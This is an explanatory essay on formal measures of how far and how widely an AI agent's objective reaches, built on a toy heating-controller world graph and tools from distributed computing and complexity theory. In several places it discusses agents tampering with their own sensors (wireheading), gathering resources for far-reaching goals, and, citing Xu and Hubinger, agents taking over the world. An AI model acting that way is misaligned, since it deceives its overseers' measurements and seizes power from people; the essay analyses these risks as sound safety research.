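# Formal measures of how much of the world an objective depends on

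## Objectives, world models and graphs

An artificial agent's objective can depend on a small or very large part of the world. In *Locality of goals* (2020), the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi called this property locality and proposed to measure it by how far from the system one must look to see whether its goal holds. If the goal is that the system's own sensor reads 23, a glance at the device is enough. If the goal is that the room stays at 23 °C, checking it takes a good thermometer. If the goal is that nobody in the world dies of cancer, checking it takes medical records from every country.

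Very near goals seem to encourage tampering, because a system that needs only a reading of 23 can get it by interfering with the sensor. A system with a very far goal seems to have a reason to gather money, energy and influence, since these help with almost any large change to the world.

Computer scientists already have similar exact measures from distributed computing, the study of machines that solve a problem together by passing messages. In *Invitation to Local Algorithms*, Rozhoň (2024) credits Linial with defining the central one in 1992. AI safety researchers have built penalties for how much an agent changes its surroundings. Neither group set out to answer Shimi's question, and applying their work to it requires some care about what each quantity measures.

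### Objectives as functions

A model of the world is a list of variables, such as the temperature of a room or whether a vase is whole. A state gives each variable a value, and a history is a sequence of states. An objective (or goal) is then a function that assigns a number, or a yes or no, to every possible state or history. The sensor goal, for instance, is the function

U(x) = 1 if x_sensor = 23, and U(x) = 0 otherwise,

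where x is a state and x_sensor is the value that x gives to the sensor. The other variables can take any values at all without changing the answer.

Under this definition, the objective is something a person has written down or assumed. Shimi likewise starts from a system whose goal is known. Working out an existing machine's goal from its behaviour or internals is a separate and harder problem.

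### A heating controller and a distant vase

The model also needs a notion of distance to describe how far one must look, and a graph provides one. A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges. In a world graph, the nodes are the variables, one of which stands for the agent, and an edge joins two variables when one directly affects the other. When the direction of influence matters, each edge is an arrow from cause to effect, and the graph is called a causal graph.

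This invented example extends Shimi's thermostat to a small world. A sensor passes its reading to a heating controller, which is the agent. The controller switches a boiler, the boiler heats the room, and the room's temperature determines the sensor's reading. The power grid supplies the boiler, and the boiler puts load on the grid. Three neighbouring houses have electric heating, so the grid supplies them and they put load on it too. A line of 97 substations runs from the grid to a distant town, where the hum of the last one can shake a shelf that holds a vase.

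| Node | Value | Directly affects | Edges from the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller (the agent) | its current command | boiler | 0 |
| Sensor | a reading in °C | controller | 1 |
| Boiler | on or off | room, grid | 1 |
| Room | a temperature | sensor | 2 |
| Power grid | a voltage | boiler, three houses, substation 1 | 2 |
| Houses 1, 2 and 3 | a temperature each | grid | 3 |
| Substations 1 to 97 | a voltage each | the next node on either side | 3 to 99 |
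| Vase | whole or broken | nothing | 100 |

The sensor goal and the room goal carry over directly. The cancer goal has no counterpart in a world this small, but "all three houses are at 18 °C or more" can stand in for a goal spread over many places, and "the vase is whole" can stand in for a goal about one remote thing.

The sensor, controller, boiler and room form a loop. Much of the theory of causal graphs assumes there are no loops, so modellers remove them by making a separate copy of each variable for each moment. The sensor at one moment then affects the controller a second later. The small world includes time only where it matters.

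The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The ball of radius r around a node contains every node within distance r of it. The ball of radius 1 around the controller contains the controller, the sensor and the boiler. Radius 2 adds the room and the grid. Radius 3 adds the three houses and the first substation, bringing the total to nine nodes. After that, each increase of 1 in the radius adds one node, until the ball reaches the vase at radius 100.

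Two more numbers describe a graph as a whole. Papers on distributed algorithms, such as *Efficient Classification of Locally Checkable Problems in Regular Trees* (2022), write n for the number of nodes and Δ (delta) for the largest number of neighbours any node has. In the small world, n is 106 and Δ is 5, because the grid is connected to the boiler, three houses and a substation. Both numbers, and the distances between nodes, depend on how the modeller draws the graph. Drawing the whole power line as one node, for example, would put the vase four edges from the controller instead of a hundred.

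### Growth notation

Results about distributed algorithms usually describe how the resources an algorithm needs grow with n, ignoring constant factors, rather than what it needs on one graph. A function f(n) is O(g(n)) if there is a constant c such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for all large enough n, so O gives an upper bound. It is Ω(g(n)) if there is a constant c above zero such that f(n) ≥ c·g(n) for all large enough n, which gives a lower bound. It is Θ(g(n)) if both hold.

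For example, on a long line of nodes, a ball of radius r away from the ends holds 2r + 1 nodes, which is Θ(r). In a large tree where every node except the leaves has three neighbours, a ball of radius r that stays clear of the leaves holds 3·2^r − 2 nodes, which is Θ(2^r). To hold a million nodes, a ball needs a radius of about 500,000 on the line and 19 in the tree. In the tree, the radius needed to hold n nodes grows like log n, the logarithm of n. In base 2, this is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, which is about 20 for a million.

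A much slower-growing function, log* n (read "log star"), also turns up often. It is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. Starting from 65,536, the results are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* of 65,536 is 4. Log* of 2^65536, a number with almost twenty thousand digits, is only 5. (Rozhoň stops at 2 instead of 1, which lowers every value by one but doesn't change the growth rate.) Log* n is therefore at most 5 for any network that anyone could build. It still is not a constant, and the theory treats a running time of Θ(log* n) as different in kind from one that never grows. The fastest way for the nodes of a long ring to colour themselves with three colours, so that no two neighbours match, has a running time of this order.

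### Reading, influence and change

Three different sets of variables are easy to confuse: those an objective takes as inputs, those that can influence its inputs, and those the agent changes in pursuing the objective.

An objective reads a variable if changing that variable alone changes the objective's value in at least one state. The set of these variables is the objective's support. The sensor goal and the vase goal each have a support of one variable, though the vase goal's variable is a hundred edges away. The goal about the houses has a support of three variables.

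A variable's causal ancestors are all the variables with a directed path of causes leading to it. The room affects the sensor, the boiler affects the room, the controller and the grid affect the boiler, and every house and substation affects the grid, so all of these are ancestors of the sensor. The sensor goal depends directly on one variable, but 104 others can influence that variable, which is all of them except the vase, because the vase affects nothing.

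*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a formal account of intention in causal models, uses the fact that an agent's decision does not influence a variable if no path runs from the decision to it. Cutting the power line anywhere would therefore prevent the controller from affecting the vase. If the line is intact, the graph allows an influence, but the graph alone does not show how large it is, and one household boiler is very unlikely to shake a shelf 97 substations away.

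An agent's affected set contains the variables whose values differ from a baseline, so it depends on both the agent's actions and the choice of baseline. Suppose the baseline is a controller that does nothing. On a cold night, a controller with the sensor goal switches on the boiler, which affects the sensor, the room and the grid, although the room and the grid are not inputs to its goal. A controller with the vase goal might do best to leave everything off. Its affected set would then be empty, even though its objective reaches further than any other in this world.

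Shimi's proposal is about reading, as is the complexity that distributed computing assigns to a problem in its own setting. The worries about tampering and resources depend on influence, and impact penalties measure change. A large value for reading, influence or change is not by itself evidence of a large value for either of the others.

### Where the proposal came from

Shimi's *Locality of goals* belongs to a sequence that Shimi, Collman and colleagues described in *Toying With Goal-Directedness* as a place for "not fully polished posts" on what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Most of Shimi's earlier posts were about what makes a system goal-directed. This one is about the goals themselves and starts from two older ways of sorting them.

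One came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett granted a thermostat a few beliefs and desires, such as the belief that the room is too cold, but then took most of this back because nothing in the mechanism is about heat. If the same mechanism were connected to other inputs and outputs, it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As it gained a camera, a position signal and some power of reasoning, it would work in fewer and fewer settings, until in practice only one reading of its states fit. Shimi concluded that a basic thermostat's goal lies wholly in its sensor's input, whereas human goals depend on things further away.

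The other came from a conversation with Evan Hubinger, also an AI safety researcher. If we draw a boundary around a system, its goal can be a function of the environment outside, the input that crosses inwards, the output that crosses outwards, or the system's internal state. Most human goals concern the environment, while the simple thermostat's goal concerns its input. A robot that only twitches has a goal about its output, and someone who wants only to feel good has a goal about their internal state. Many goals mix these types. Shimi added the idea that distance underlies much of the difference between them, and could be measured as the radius of a ball around the system in some model of the world.

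The link to distributed computing appeared only in the comments. One reader compared the idea with abstraction. From far enough away, only a summary of a variable matters, so a goal about distant things depends on nearby things only through such summaries. Shimi replied that the intuition behind locality had come from distributed computing, where the word means both the number of rounds of communication a problem needs and how far through the network a machine must look to work out its own answer. The two agree because messages cross one edge per round, so information takes at least T rounds to travel between nodes at distance T (*Descriptive combinatorics and distributed algorithms*, 2022). Shimi then mentioned a newer measure, volume, which counts the nodes a machine has to look at and requires only that they be connected. The vase example came from a different commenter, who objected that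 distance alone gives one vase across the galaxy the same score as the whole galaxy.

Little has come of the post, which Shimi called "far from a formalization". It drew modest attention. LessWrong's *Goal Directedness* index lists it with 16 points and eight comments, compared with 61 points and 43 comments for a post by Rohin Shah on whether people will build goal-directed agents. The last post or comment to link back to it, *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (October 2021), touches on the subject only in a remark that the objectives a trained system picks up might turn out harmlessly odd, for instance "very local". Limited searches found no paper that makes Shimi's definition precise and proves something about it.

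The nearest formal work is *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, in which Hubinger and Mark Xu gave each of Hubinger's four categories a mathematical type, using sets of environment states, observations, internal states and actions together with probabilities for how each leads to the next. A footnote points to Shimi's post, but the types don't measure distance, so a goal about one room and a goal about every paperclip in the universe both count as goals about the environment. Xu and Hubinger also found that behaviour rarely reveals the type. A thermostat's readings match its internal states one for one, so it is equally simple to describe the device as valuing either. Shimi's measure avoids this problem only by assuming the goal is known, so the problem would return if someone applied the measure to a trained system.

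*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) informally describes the far end of the scale as "broadly-scoped goals", which apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. This definition combines several properties that a formal measure would have to separate, since a goal can last for centuries but concern a single room.

Most of the mathematical work has gone into measuring directedness instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a decision by how well one can predict it on the assumption that it optimises a given utility function. A controller that reliably pursues a goal about its own sensor can score as high as one that reliably pursues a goal about the whole street, because the score measures how well decisions fit the goal, regardless of how much of the world the goal covers. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness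 is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score can be objective, partly because nobody has a principled way to tell a system directed at one goal from a system directed at a finer-grained version of it. Their doubt also applies to reach, because "keep the reading at 23" and "keep the room at 23" may fit the same record of behaviour, even though the second goal is about something further from the controller.

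## Radius: how far one must look to evaluate an objective

In *Locality of goals*, Shimi defines locality as "inversely proportional to the minimum radius of a ball, centered at the system" needed to evaluate the goal, so a smaller radius means a more local goal. The radius is easier to work with than its inverse, because a goal about the system's own output has a radius of 0, which has no inverse.

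The post does not spell out what makes a ball enough. An exact version, which goes beyond what Shimi wrote, compares pairs of states:

The radius of an objective U is the smallest r such that U(x) = U(y) whenever states x and y agree on every variable within distance r of the agent.

Once everything inside the ball is fixed, nothing outside it can change the result of evaluating the objective. "Any two states" covers all combinations of values, even very unlikely ones, such as a sensor that reads 23 in a freezing room.

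A radius of 0 is too small for the sensor goal in the heating-controller world, because two states can share the same command while the sensor reads 23 in one and 22 in the other. A radius of 1 is enough because it includes the sensor. The same reasoning applies to the other goals.

| Objective | Radius |
|---|---|
| The controller's command is "on" | 0 |
| The sensor reads 23 | 1 |
| The boiler is on | 1 |
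| The room is at 23 °C | 2 |
| All three houses are at 18 °C or more | 3 |
| The vase is whole | 100 |

If a world has finitely many variables that can all vary independently, the radius is the distance to the furthest variable in the objective's support. A ball that leaves out a variable in the support is too small, because changing that variable alone can change the objective's value. If a ball contains the whole support, any two states that agree inside it have the same value, because we can turn one into the other by changing the outside variables one at a time, and none of these changes affects the value.

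The radius does not measure how much a variable matters. Suppose U = R + 0.001·V, where R is 1 if the room is at 23 °C, V is 1 if the vase is whole, and both are otherwise 0. The vase counts for a thousandth as much as the room, but the radius is 100. One could instead require U(x) and U(y) to be equal only within some small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, the radius drops to 2.

### Hubinger's four classes

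Hubinger distinguishes goals about the environment from goals about a system's input, output or internal state. If a single node represents the agent, goals about its output or internal state have a radius of 0, and goals about its input have a radius of 1. Goals about the environment can have any radius of 1 or more.

The classes and the radius therefore overlap only partly. The boiler is part of the environment but is as close to the controller as the sensor is. Shimi's worry that local goals encourage tampering, or wireheading, makes sense for the sensor goal. If the goal is instead that the boiler is on, the controller has no reading to fake, and switching the boiler on achieves the goal. The risk depends on which side of the boundary a variable lies, which the radius does not measure.

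Goals with a radius of 0 or 1 can also lead to different behaviour. In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an agent that values its internal states might alter them directly, while one that values its observations might build itself a virtual reality. Xu and Hubinger were unsure whether an agent that values only its own actions is wireheading, and took this as a hint that the concept of wireheading is confused.

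Shimi thought the position of the ball's centre within the system probably does not matter, because broad classes of locality matter more than exact distances. Moving the centre by k edges changes any radius by at most k. For example, moving it from the controller to the sensor changes the radius from 1 to 0 for the sensor goal, from 2 to 1 for the room goal, from 3 to 4 for the houses and from 100 to 101 for the vase. For a system with parts in several countries, k could be large enough to matter.

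### Time as another direction

If the model includes time, the ball also extends into the past and the future. Shimi illustrated this with a series of twitching robots, each less short-sighted than the one before. The first simply twitches, the second tries to maximise its twitching over the next second, the third over the next two seconds, and so on, up to the last, over the rest of time.

In a graph with time, every edge leads from one moment to the next. If the moments are a second apart, anything t seconds away is at least t edges away. In the small world, the goal that the sensor reads 23 throughout the next hour has a radius of 3,600, while the goal that the vase is whole 100 seconds from now has a radius of 100. If the moments were a minute apart, the radius of the sensor goal would be 60. A single number mixes distance with duration, and the modeller's choice of time step determines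 how many edges a given duration counts for. Giving a radius in space and a separate horizon in time is clearer.

Shimi also distinguished short-sighted goals from short-term ones. Wanting an ice cream is short-term because the goal ends once one has eaten it, while wanting world peace is long-term because keeping the peace constrains the whole future. A long-term goal can still be short-sighted, as in Shimi's example of needing, at every time t (in hours), to eat an ice cream between t − 4 and t + 4.

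The exact definition gives a different classification from Shimi's for this example. To decide whether a whole history satisfies the rule, one must check every eight-hour window in it, so the horizon has no limit. The horizon is four hours only for the narrower question of whether the rule holds at one particular time. Keeping Shimi's classification requires treating the objective as a series of verdicts, one for each moment, and reporting the largest horizon any verdict needs. Even "eat an ice cream at some point" has an unlimited horizon, because a long stretch without ice cream does not rule out eating one later.

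Finding the radius from the support can also fail when time is infinite. For example, if the goal is for the sensor to read 23 infinitely often, changing one reading never changes whether the goal is met, so the support is empty. Yet no finite stretch of readings is enough to determine whether the goal is met. The definition in terms of pairs of states still correctly implies that no finite radius is enough.

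Many objectives add up rewards over time and give later ones less weight. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* calls an agent "time-limited myopic" if only the present moment counts, and far-sighted if each moment counts about as much as the next. For a case in between, suppose the controller earns a reward of 1 for every second that the sensor reads 23, and each second counts 1% less than the one before. The most it can earn is 100. The exact horizon is infinite, but with a tolerance of 1 it is 459 seconds, because all later rewards add up to less than 1.

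Xu and Hubinger doubted that a short horizon makes an agent safe. They discussed an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a chess player could care about a move, keeping a bishop, winning, the respect that winning brings, or a fulfilling life. Agents anywhere in this range still choose actions for their consequences, so Xu and Hubinger thought such agents would take over the world if they could do it fast enough.

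### A ball centred elsewhere

Shimi suggested an alternative that allows the ball's centre to be anywhere in the world. The score is then the distance from the system to the centre plus the ball's radius. Shimi expected this to give similar numbers to the first definition.

In a graph, the smallest possible sum of the agent's distance to a ball's center and the ball's radius equals the original radius. Suppose a ball of radius s around some node c is enough to evaluate the objective, and c is d edges from the agent. Everything in that ball is within d + s edges of the agent, so a ball of radius d + s around the agent is also enough. The sum can therefore never be smaller than the original radius, and it equals that radius when c is the agent and s is as small as possible.

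The alternative is informative only if one reports the ball's radius and the distance to its centre separately. The vase goal needs a ball of radius 0 centred 100 edges away. The goal about the houses needs a ball of radius 1 centred on the grid, which is two edges away. A goal that depends on every variable in the small world needs a ball of radius 51 centred 49 edges away. Adding radius and distance gives 100 for both this goal and the vase goal, so the complaint that one distant vase scores like a whole galaxy applies to the sum on a small scale.

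### Screens and memories

Suppose a camera watches the vase and sends its picture through 150 relays to a screen one edge from the controller. As long as the equipment works, the screen shows a whole vase exactly when the vase is whole. If the definition compared only states that occur in normal operation, looking at the screen would be enough to evaluate the vase goal, and the goal's radius would fall from 100 to 1.

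This would also erase the difference between Shimi's first two examples. In a normal house the sensor's reading matches the room's temperature, so the room goal would have a radius of 1, just like the sensor goal. The two goals differ only when the sensor is wrong, which tampering can cause.

A ball must therefore be enough to evaluate the goal even under interventions, which set variables to chosen values regardless of their usual causes. If one holds everything within 99 edges of the controller fixed, including the screen, and then breaks the vase, the goal's value changes, so the radius is still 100. The exact definition already meets this requirement because it covers all combinations of values. However, the model can only contain variables that can change separately. It couldn't list the room's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because no intervention could change one without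 the other.

A comment under *Locality of goals* raised a similar problem about memory. A system can check most goals by consulting its own memory, and for complicated goals it has to, because it can't perceive everything at once. A controller that inspects three houses in turn, for example, has to remember the first two. If memory counts as a place to look, nearly every goal has a radius of about 0. Interventions deal with this problem as they do with the screen, because writing "whole" into the controller's memory does not mend a broken vase.

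The commenter then suggested that there are no environment goals at all. A system can only check its input, internal state and output, so from its own point of view every radius might be about 1.

A short calculation supports part of this. Suppose the controller chooses its commands to maximise the expected value of U. Now replace U with

U′(o, a) = E[U | o, a],

where o stands for the controller's readings and a for its commands. For the vase goal, U′ is the probability that the vase is whole, given those readings and commands. Averaging U′ over the possible readings gives the same expected value as U for every plan, so the controller issues the same commands under either objective. Leaving time aside, U′ has a radius of at most 1.

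U and U′ are still different functions. If the vase breaks while the readings and commands stay the same, U changes and U′ does not. The radius of a known objective is therefore well defined, but someone who sees only the controller's behaviour can't tell whether it is 1 or 100.

### How certain the check must be

The same commenter pointed out that nobody can be certain of having met a goal about the outside world. Someone who wants an ice cream could search everywhere light can reach and still have been fooled by a magician or a virtual-reality machine, so the goal of eating an ice cream with certainty would have a locality of zero. The commenter proposed adding a probability threshold p and asking how far the system must look to know, with probability above p, that it has achieved the goal.

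The exact radius needs no such threshold, because it depends only on which variables determine the value. Checking the value does need one, because every instrument makes mistakes. But with a threshold, reading the screen can again count as checking the value.

Suppose that nine vases in ten are whole, and that the camera sends the wrong picture once in a thousand times. If the picture shows a whole vase, the vase is whole with probability 0.9999. If it shows a broken vase, the vase is broken with probability 0.991. When p is 0.99, the controller only has to look at the screen, at a distance of 1. When p is 0.999, a picture of a broken vase is not reliable enough. Looking at the cable doesn't help, because the fault is in the camera, so the controller has to examine the vase itself, 100 edges away. When p is 0.85, the controller doesn't have to look at anything, because the vase has a 0.9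 probability of being whole before any observation.

The distance one must check therefore depends on the threshold and the odds of each fault as well as the objective, and no definition of the radius can replace it. In this example, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the distance by a hundred. The commenter thought that how much certainty a system will seek is itself a safety question.

Memory also remains a problem for checking. If the controller examined the vase a minute ago, it may meet the threshold from memory alone, at a distance of 0. The commenter asked whether to count the distance over which the system gathered its information instead. A simple way to do that is to assume the system starts with an empty memory.

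### A room that moves

For almost any goal about the environment, there is no limit to how far one might have to look in the worst case. "Keep this room above 23 degrees" seems fairly local, but the commenter noted that someone could move the room across the continent, or cut it into four pieces and send each to a different galaxy. The commenter expected the measure to give nearly all environment goals a locality of about zero and everything else a locality of about one.

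This doesn't happen in a fixed graph, because the nodes are variables rather than places. The node for the room's temperature is two edges from the controller wherever the room is. But the graph only hides the problem, since moving the room would disconnect it from the boiler and make the graph wrong.

A better model includes the move. Suppose one node next to the controller records where the room is, and each place has a node for its temperature. The node for the room's usual place is two edges away, and the node for the distant town is 100 edges away. The objective then depends on the temperature at whichever place the first node indicates. Its radius is 100, because the room might be in the town.

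One can also define the radius at a single state x as the smallest r such that every state that agrees with x within distance r has the same value as x. This radius is 2 when the room is at home and 100 when the room is in the town. The original radius is the maximum over all states. If the room is at home 99% of the time, one could report that a radius of 2 is enough in 99% of cases and a radius of 100 is enough in all of them.

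This restores the intuition that the room goal is local, but someone has to supply the probabilities, and they depend on the agent. A controller that could arrange for the room to be moved would change the typical radius of its own goal, so the typical radius is no longer a property of the objective alone.

The commenter also noticed a way to cheat. If a system can have parts anywhere, placing one next to each thing it needs to check makes any goal local. Measuring from the node that makes the decision prevents this for the heating controller, however many thermometers it has, but not for a system whose decisions are spread over many machines.

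### Whose graph, and how fine

It is also unclear whether to measure distance in the system's model of the world or in ours. The comment described a system whose success people can confirm by looking at a memory cell 30 cm from it, while the system itself must check one 200 miles away. The commenter would use the 200 miles, because how far people have to look doesn't help predict how the system will behave.

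Under the exact definition, the radius does not depend on who evaluates the objective. If the objective depends on the distant cell, the near cell only displays information about it, like any other screen. This resolves the example if both models contain the same variables in the same places.

Suppose instead that the controller's model wrongly places the vase on top of the boiler. The vase goal then has a radius of 2 in the controller's model and 100 in ours. The controller's model is the better guide to what the controller will do, since it may leave the boiler off to keep the vase from shaking, but our model is more accurate about where the vase is. The commenter proposed using a system's model to identify what the system has to check, and ours to measure how far away that is. This would require extracting the system's model and translating it.

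Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. They also showed that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. A highly capable agent is therefore less likely to be wrong about where the vase is, if its tasks depend on the vase's location. The theorem does not cover a simple thermostat. The extracted model also predicts only how the world will respond, and does not show which of its variables the agent's objective depends on.

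Even two accurate models of the same world can give different radii if one is more detailed. Suppose a modeller divides the edge between the boiler and the grid into ten edges, perhaps to show the parts of a cable. The radius of the goal about the houses rises from 3 to 12 and that of the vase goal from 100 to 109, while the radii of the sensor and room goals stay the same.

The order of the two goals can change too. If the modeller instead divides the wire between the sensor and the controller into ten edges, the shortest path to the sensor has three edges and runs through the boiler and the room. The sensor goal then has a radius of 3, while the room goal still has a radius of 2, so the sensor goal, which Shimi called "probably maximally local", is less local than the room goal.

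Giving each edge a length fixes this. A ten-metre wire divided into ten one-metre pieces is still ten metres long, so dividing edges has no effect on the radius. But the modeller must then choose what to measure, since a satellite link is very long in metres but short in seconds of delay. Without lengths, dividing every edge into the same number of pieces does less harm than dividing only some of them, because it multiplies every radius by the same factor and preserves their order.

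Some comparisons of radius depend less on the choice of model than others. The vase goal has a larger radius than the room goal in any version of the small world where the vase is further from the controller than the room is, but dividing a single wire reversed the order of the sensor and room goals.

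## Size: how many parts of the world an objective uses

Even when everyone agrees on the graph, an objective that depends on one vase across the galaxy has the same radius as one that depends on the whole galaxy. A commenter on *Locality of goals* raised this objection and doubted that locality should be a single number. An objective usually depends on a region, possibly in several pieces, so one could report the region's distance and size separately.

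For anyone who still wanted one number, the commenter suggested covering everything needed to check the goal with balls of radius at least k and adding up the radii. The smallest possible total measures the goal's size. (The comment takes the inverse, as Shimi does.) Without the minimum radius, every goal would have size 0, because a ball of radius 0 contains one node and enough of these balls could cover any goal.

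With k = 1, the vase goal scores 1, and so does the goal about the three houses, because one ball centred on the grid contains all three houses. The goal that depends on every variable scores 35. One ball around the grid, one around the sensor and 33 along the rest of the power line cover the whole world, and no set of balls with a lower score does.

This breaks the tie but ignores distance, since a vase in the next room scores the same as one across the galaxy. Adding radii also understates large regions in graphs that branch. In a tree where every node has three neighbours, a ball of radius 20 contains over three million nodes but adds no more to the total than twenty vases scattered far apart.

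Volume, the measure from distributed computing that Shimi mentioned, avoids the second problem by counting nodes directly. Rosenbaum and Suomela proposed it in *Seeing Far vs. Seeing Wide* (2019) because distance is the wrong measure of the work many programs do. When a single computer works on a huge network, each node it looks up adds work, however near or far that node is.

### Four counts

The number of variables an objective uses can mean at least four things. An example objective is the rule "if switch A is on, check lamp B, otherwise check lamp C", where the answer is yes if the checked lamp is lit.

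The support of this objective has three variables. Changing only B matters when A is on, changing only C matters when A is off, and changing only A matters when exactly one lamp is lit. Complexity theorists call these the relevant variables. *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables* (2018) calls a function with at most t relevant variables a t-junta.

The connected region is the smallest connected set of nodes that contains both the agent and the support. Its size depends on where the switch and the lamps are in the world graph.

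The adaptive count is the number of variables an inspector must read in the worst case, if each choice can depend on the values already read. Here it is 2, because the inspector reads A and then only the lamp that A selects. Buhrman and de Wolf (2000), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, describe such a procedure as a tree. Each branching point is a variable to read, each leaf is an answer, and the count is the depth of the shallowest tree that is right in every state.

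A certificate is a set of variables whose values in a given state determine the answer, whatever the other variables are. If A is on and B is lit, then A and B form a certificate for "yes". If both lamps are lit, they also form one. No single variable is enough, so the smallest certificate in every state has two variables.

The certificate count can be much lower than the adaptive count because whoever picks the certificate already knows the state. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a task in which everyone knows a state z and a checker examines an unknown state x. The checker must accept if x is z and reject if the function's value at x differs from its value at z. For the goal that all three houses are warm, one cold house is enough to certify "no", while certifying "yes" takes all three. An inspector who does not know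 the state may have to read all three even when the answer is "no".

The gap is wider for ten streets of ten houses when the goal is for every street to have at least one lit house. One lit house from each street certifies "yes", and one completely dark street certifies "no", so ten variables are always enough to certify the answer. An inspector may still have to read all 100. Buhrman and de Wolf discuss the general form of this function and show that the adaptive count is never more than the largest "yes" certificate multiplied by the largest "no" certificate, a product that is exactly 100 here.

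The product comes from reading the variables in rounds. A "yes" certificate and a "no" certificate must disagree about some variable, since otherwise a single state could contain both. In each round, the inspector picks a "yes" certificate that is still possible and reads all its variables. This takes at most ten readings and includes at least one new variable from every "no" certificate that is still possible. After ten rounds, the inspector has read every variable in any "no" certificate that is still possible, and so knows the answer.

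The support can also be far larger than the adaptive count. Replacing each lamp in the switch example with another switch and two lamps increases the support from three variables to seven, but the inspector needs only one more reading. *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables* uses the same step, adding a new switch that chooses between two copies of a function. Repeating the step gives a support of 2^d − 1 variables with d readings, or 1,048,575 variables with 20 readings. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020) notes that this is the largest support possible for yes-or-no variables.

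The room that might move has a similar structure. It could be anywhere in the model, so the support includes the temperature of every place, but an inspector only has to read where the room is and then the temperature there. Buhrman and de Wolf's "address function" is a version with yes-or-no variables. With 20 variables for the location and one for each of 1,048,576 places, the support has 1,048,596 variables and the inspector reads 21. The adaptive count therefore agrees with the intuition that the room goal is small, and it doesn't require estimating how often the room moves.

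The counts for several goals in the small world are as follows.

| Objective | Radius | Support | Connected region | Adaptive count | Certificate for yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| The room is at 23 °C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| All three houses are at 18 °C or more | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 / 1 |
| The vase is whole | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
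| All 106 variables are in their normal range | 100 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 106 / 1 |

### Connected regions bring distance back

In the adaptive count, the inspector can read any variable in the world, and each read counts the same. Volume, in Rosenbaum and Suomela's model, allows each step to reveal only a neighbour of a node already visited, so the visited nodes always form a connected region around the starting point.

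Counting the nodes in the smallest connected region that contains the agent and everything the goal depends on makes distance matter again. A goal about one vase 1,000,000 edges away has a support of 1, but its smallest connected region has 1,000,001 nodes: the agent, the vase and the 999,999 nodes between them. The nodes in between don't affect the goal's value and count only because they connect the agent to the vase.

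On a long line, the size of the connected region hardly separates the vase from everything else, as the 101 and 106 in the table show. This measure works much better in a world that is wide in every direction. In a three-dimensional grid where each node has six neighbours, a ball of radius 1,000,000 contains about 1.3 × 10^18 nodes, while a path from its centre to a vase at its edge contains 1,000,001. A goal about the whole ball and a goal about the vase have the same radius, but their connected regions differ in size by a factor of more than a trillion. The measure therefore answers the vase-and-galaxy objection and still accounts for the distance to the vase.

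Whether to count the nodes on the way to the vase depends on the purpose of the measure. A robot that has to travel to the vase must pass through them, but someone who can telephone a neighbour of the vase need not. Rosenbaum and Suomela note that requiring a connected region makes no difference for a broad range of graph problems. In those problems, every node computes its own part of the answer, whereas the vase goal specifies one remote node in advance.

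Volume combines the connected region with adaptive reading. Suppose switch A is next to the agent, and lamps B and C are at the ends of two separate lines, each 100 edges long. The region that joins the agent to the whole support has 202 nodes. A reader who checks the switch first learns which lamp matters, so they follow only one line and visit 102 nodes.

### How distance limits volume

Radius and volume cannot vary independently. For problems on graphs where no node has more than Δ neighbours, Rosenbaum and Suomela proved that

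distance ≤ volume ≤ Δ^distance + 1,

where each term is the cost of the best algorithm for the problem. The same reasoning works for a known objective on a fixed world graph, with the radius r in place of distance.

For the lower bound, take a variable in the support that is r edges from the agent. In some state, changing this variable alone changes the objective's value, so a reader who never visits it in that state would sometimes be wrong. Any connected region that contains both the agent and this variable also contains a path between them, which has at least r + 1 nodes. So the volume is at least r + 1, slightly more than the inequality requires.

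For the upper bound, a reader who visits the whole ball of radius r can always evaluate the objective, so the volume is at most the number of nodes in the ball. A ball of radius 1 has at most Δ + 1 nodes. Beyond the first step, each node has already used one edge to connect back towards the centre, so it leads to at most Δ − 1 new nodes. For r ≥ 1, the number of nodes at distance exactly r + 1 is then at most

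Δ(Δ − 1)^r ≤ Δ^r(Δ − 1) = Δ^(r+1) − Δ^r.

If the ball of radius r has at most Δ^r + 1 nodes, adding this layer gives a ball of radius r + 1 with at most Δ^(r+1) + 1 nodes. The bound therefore holds at every radius from 1 upwards. (At radius 0, the ball is a single node.)

With Δ = 3, a goal of radius r = 20 can have a volume anywhere from 21 to about three million. A single path outward has 21 nodes, while a full tree, in which every node inside the ball has three neighbours, has 3·2^20 − 2 = 3,145,726. The general bound is 3^20 + 1, or about 3.49 billion. It is over a thousand times larger than the tree because it multiplies by 3 at every step, although after the first step only two of each node's edges lead further out. Rosenbaum and Suomela constructed problems near both ends of this kind of range.

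### When there is more than one smallest set

When the variables can vary freely, a set of any shape, not just a ball, is enough to evaluate an objective if and only if it contains the whole support. The support is therefore the unique smallest such set.

This can fail when variables are correlated. Suppose X and Y are copies of one bit, so the model permits only states in which they agree. The objective "X is 1" can be evaluated from X alone or from Y alone, so {X} and {Y} are both smallest sets. Each has size 1, but the support is empty because no two permitted states differ in only one of the two variables.

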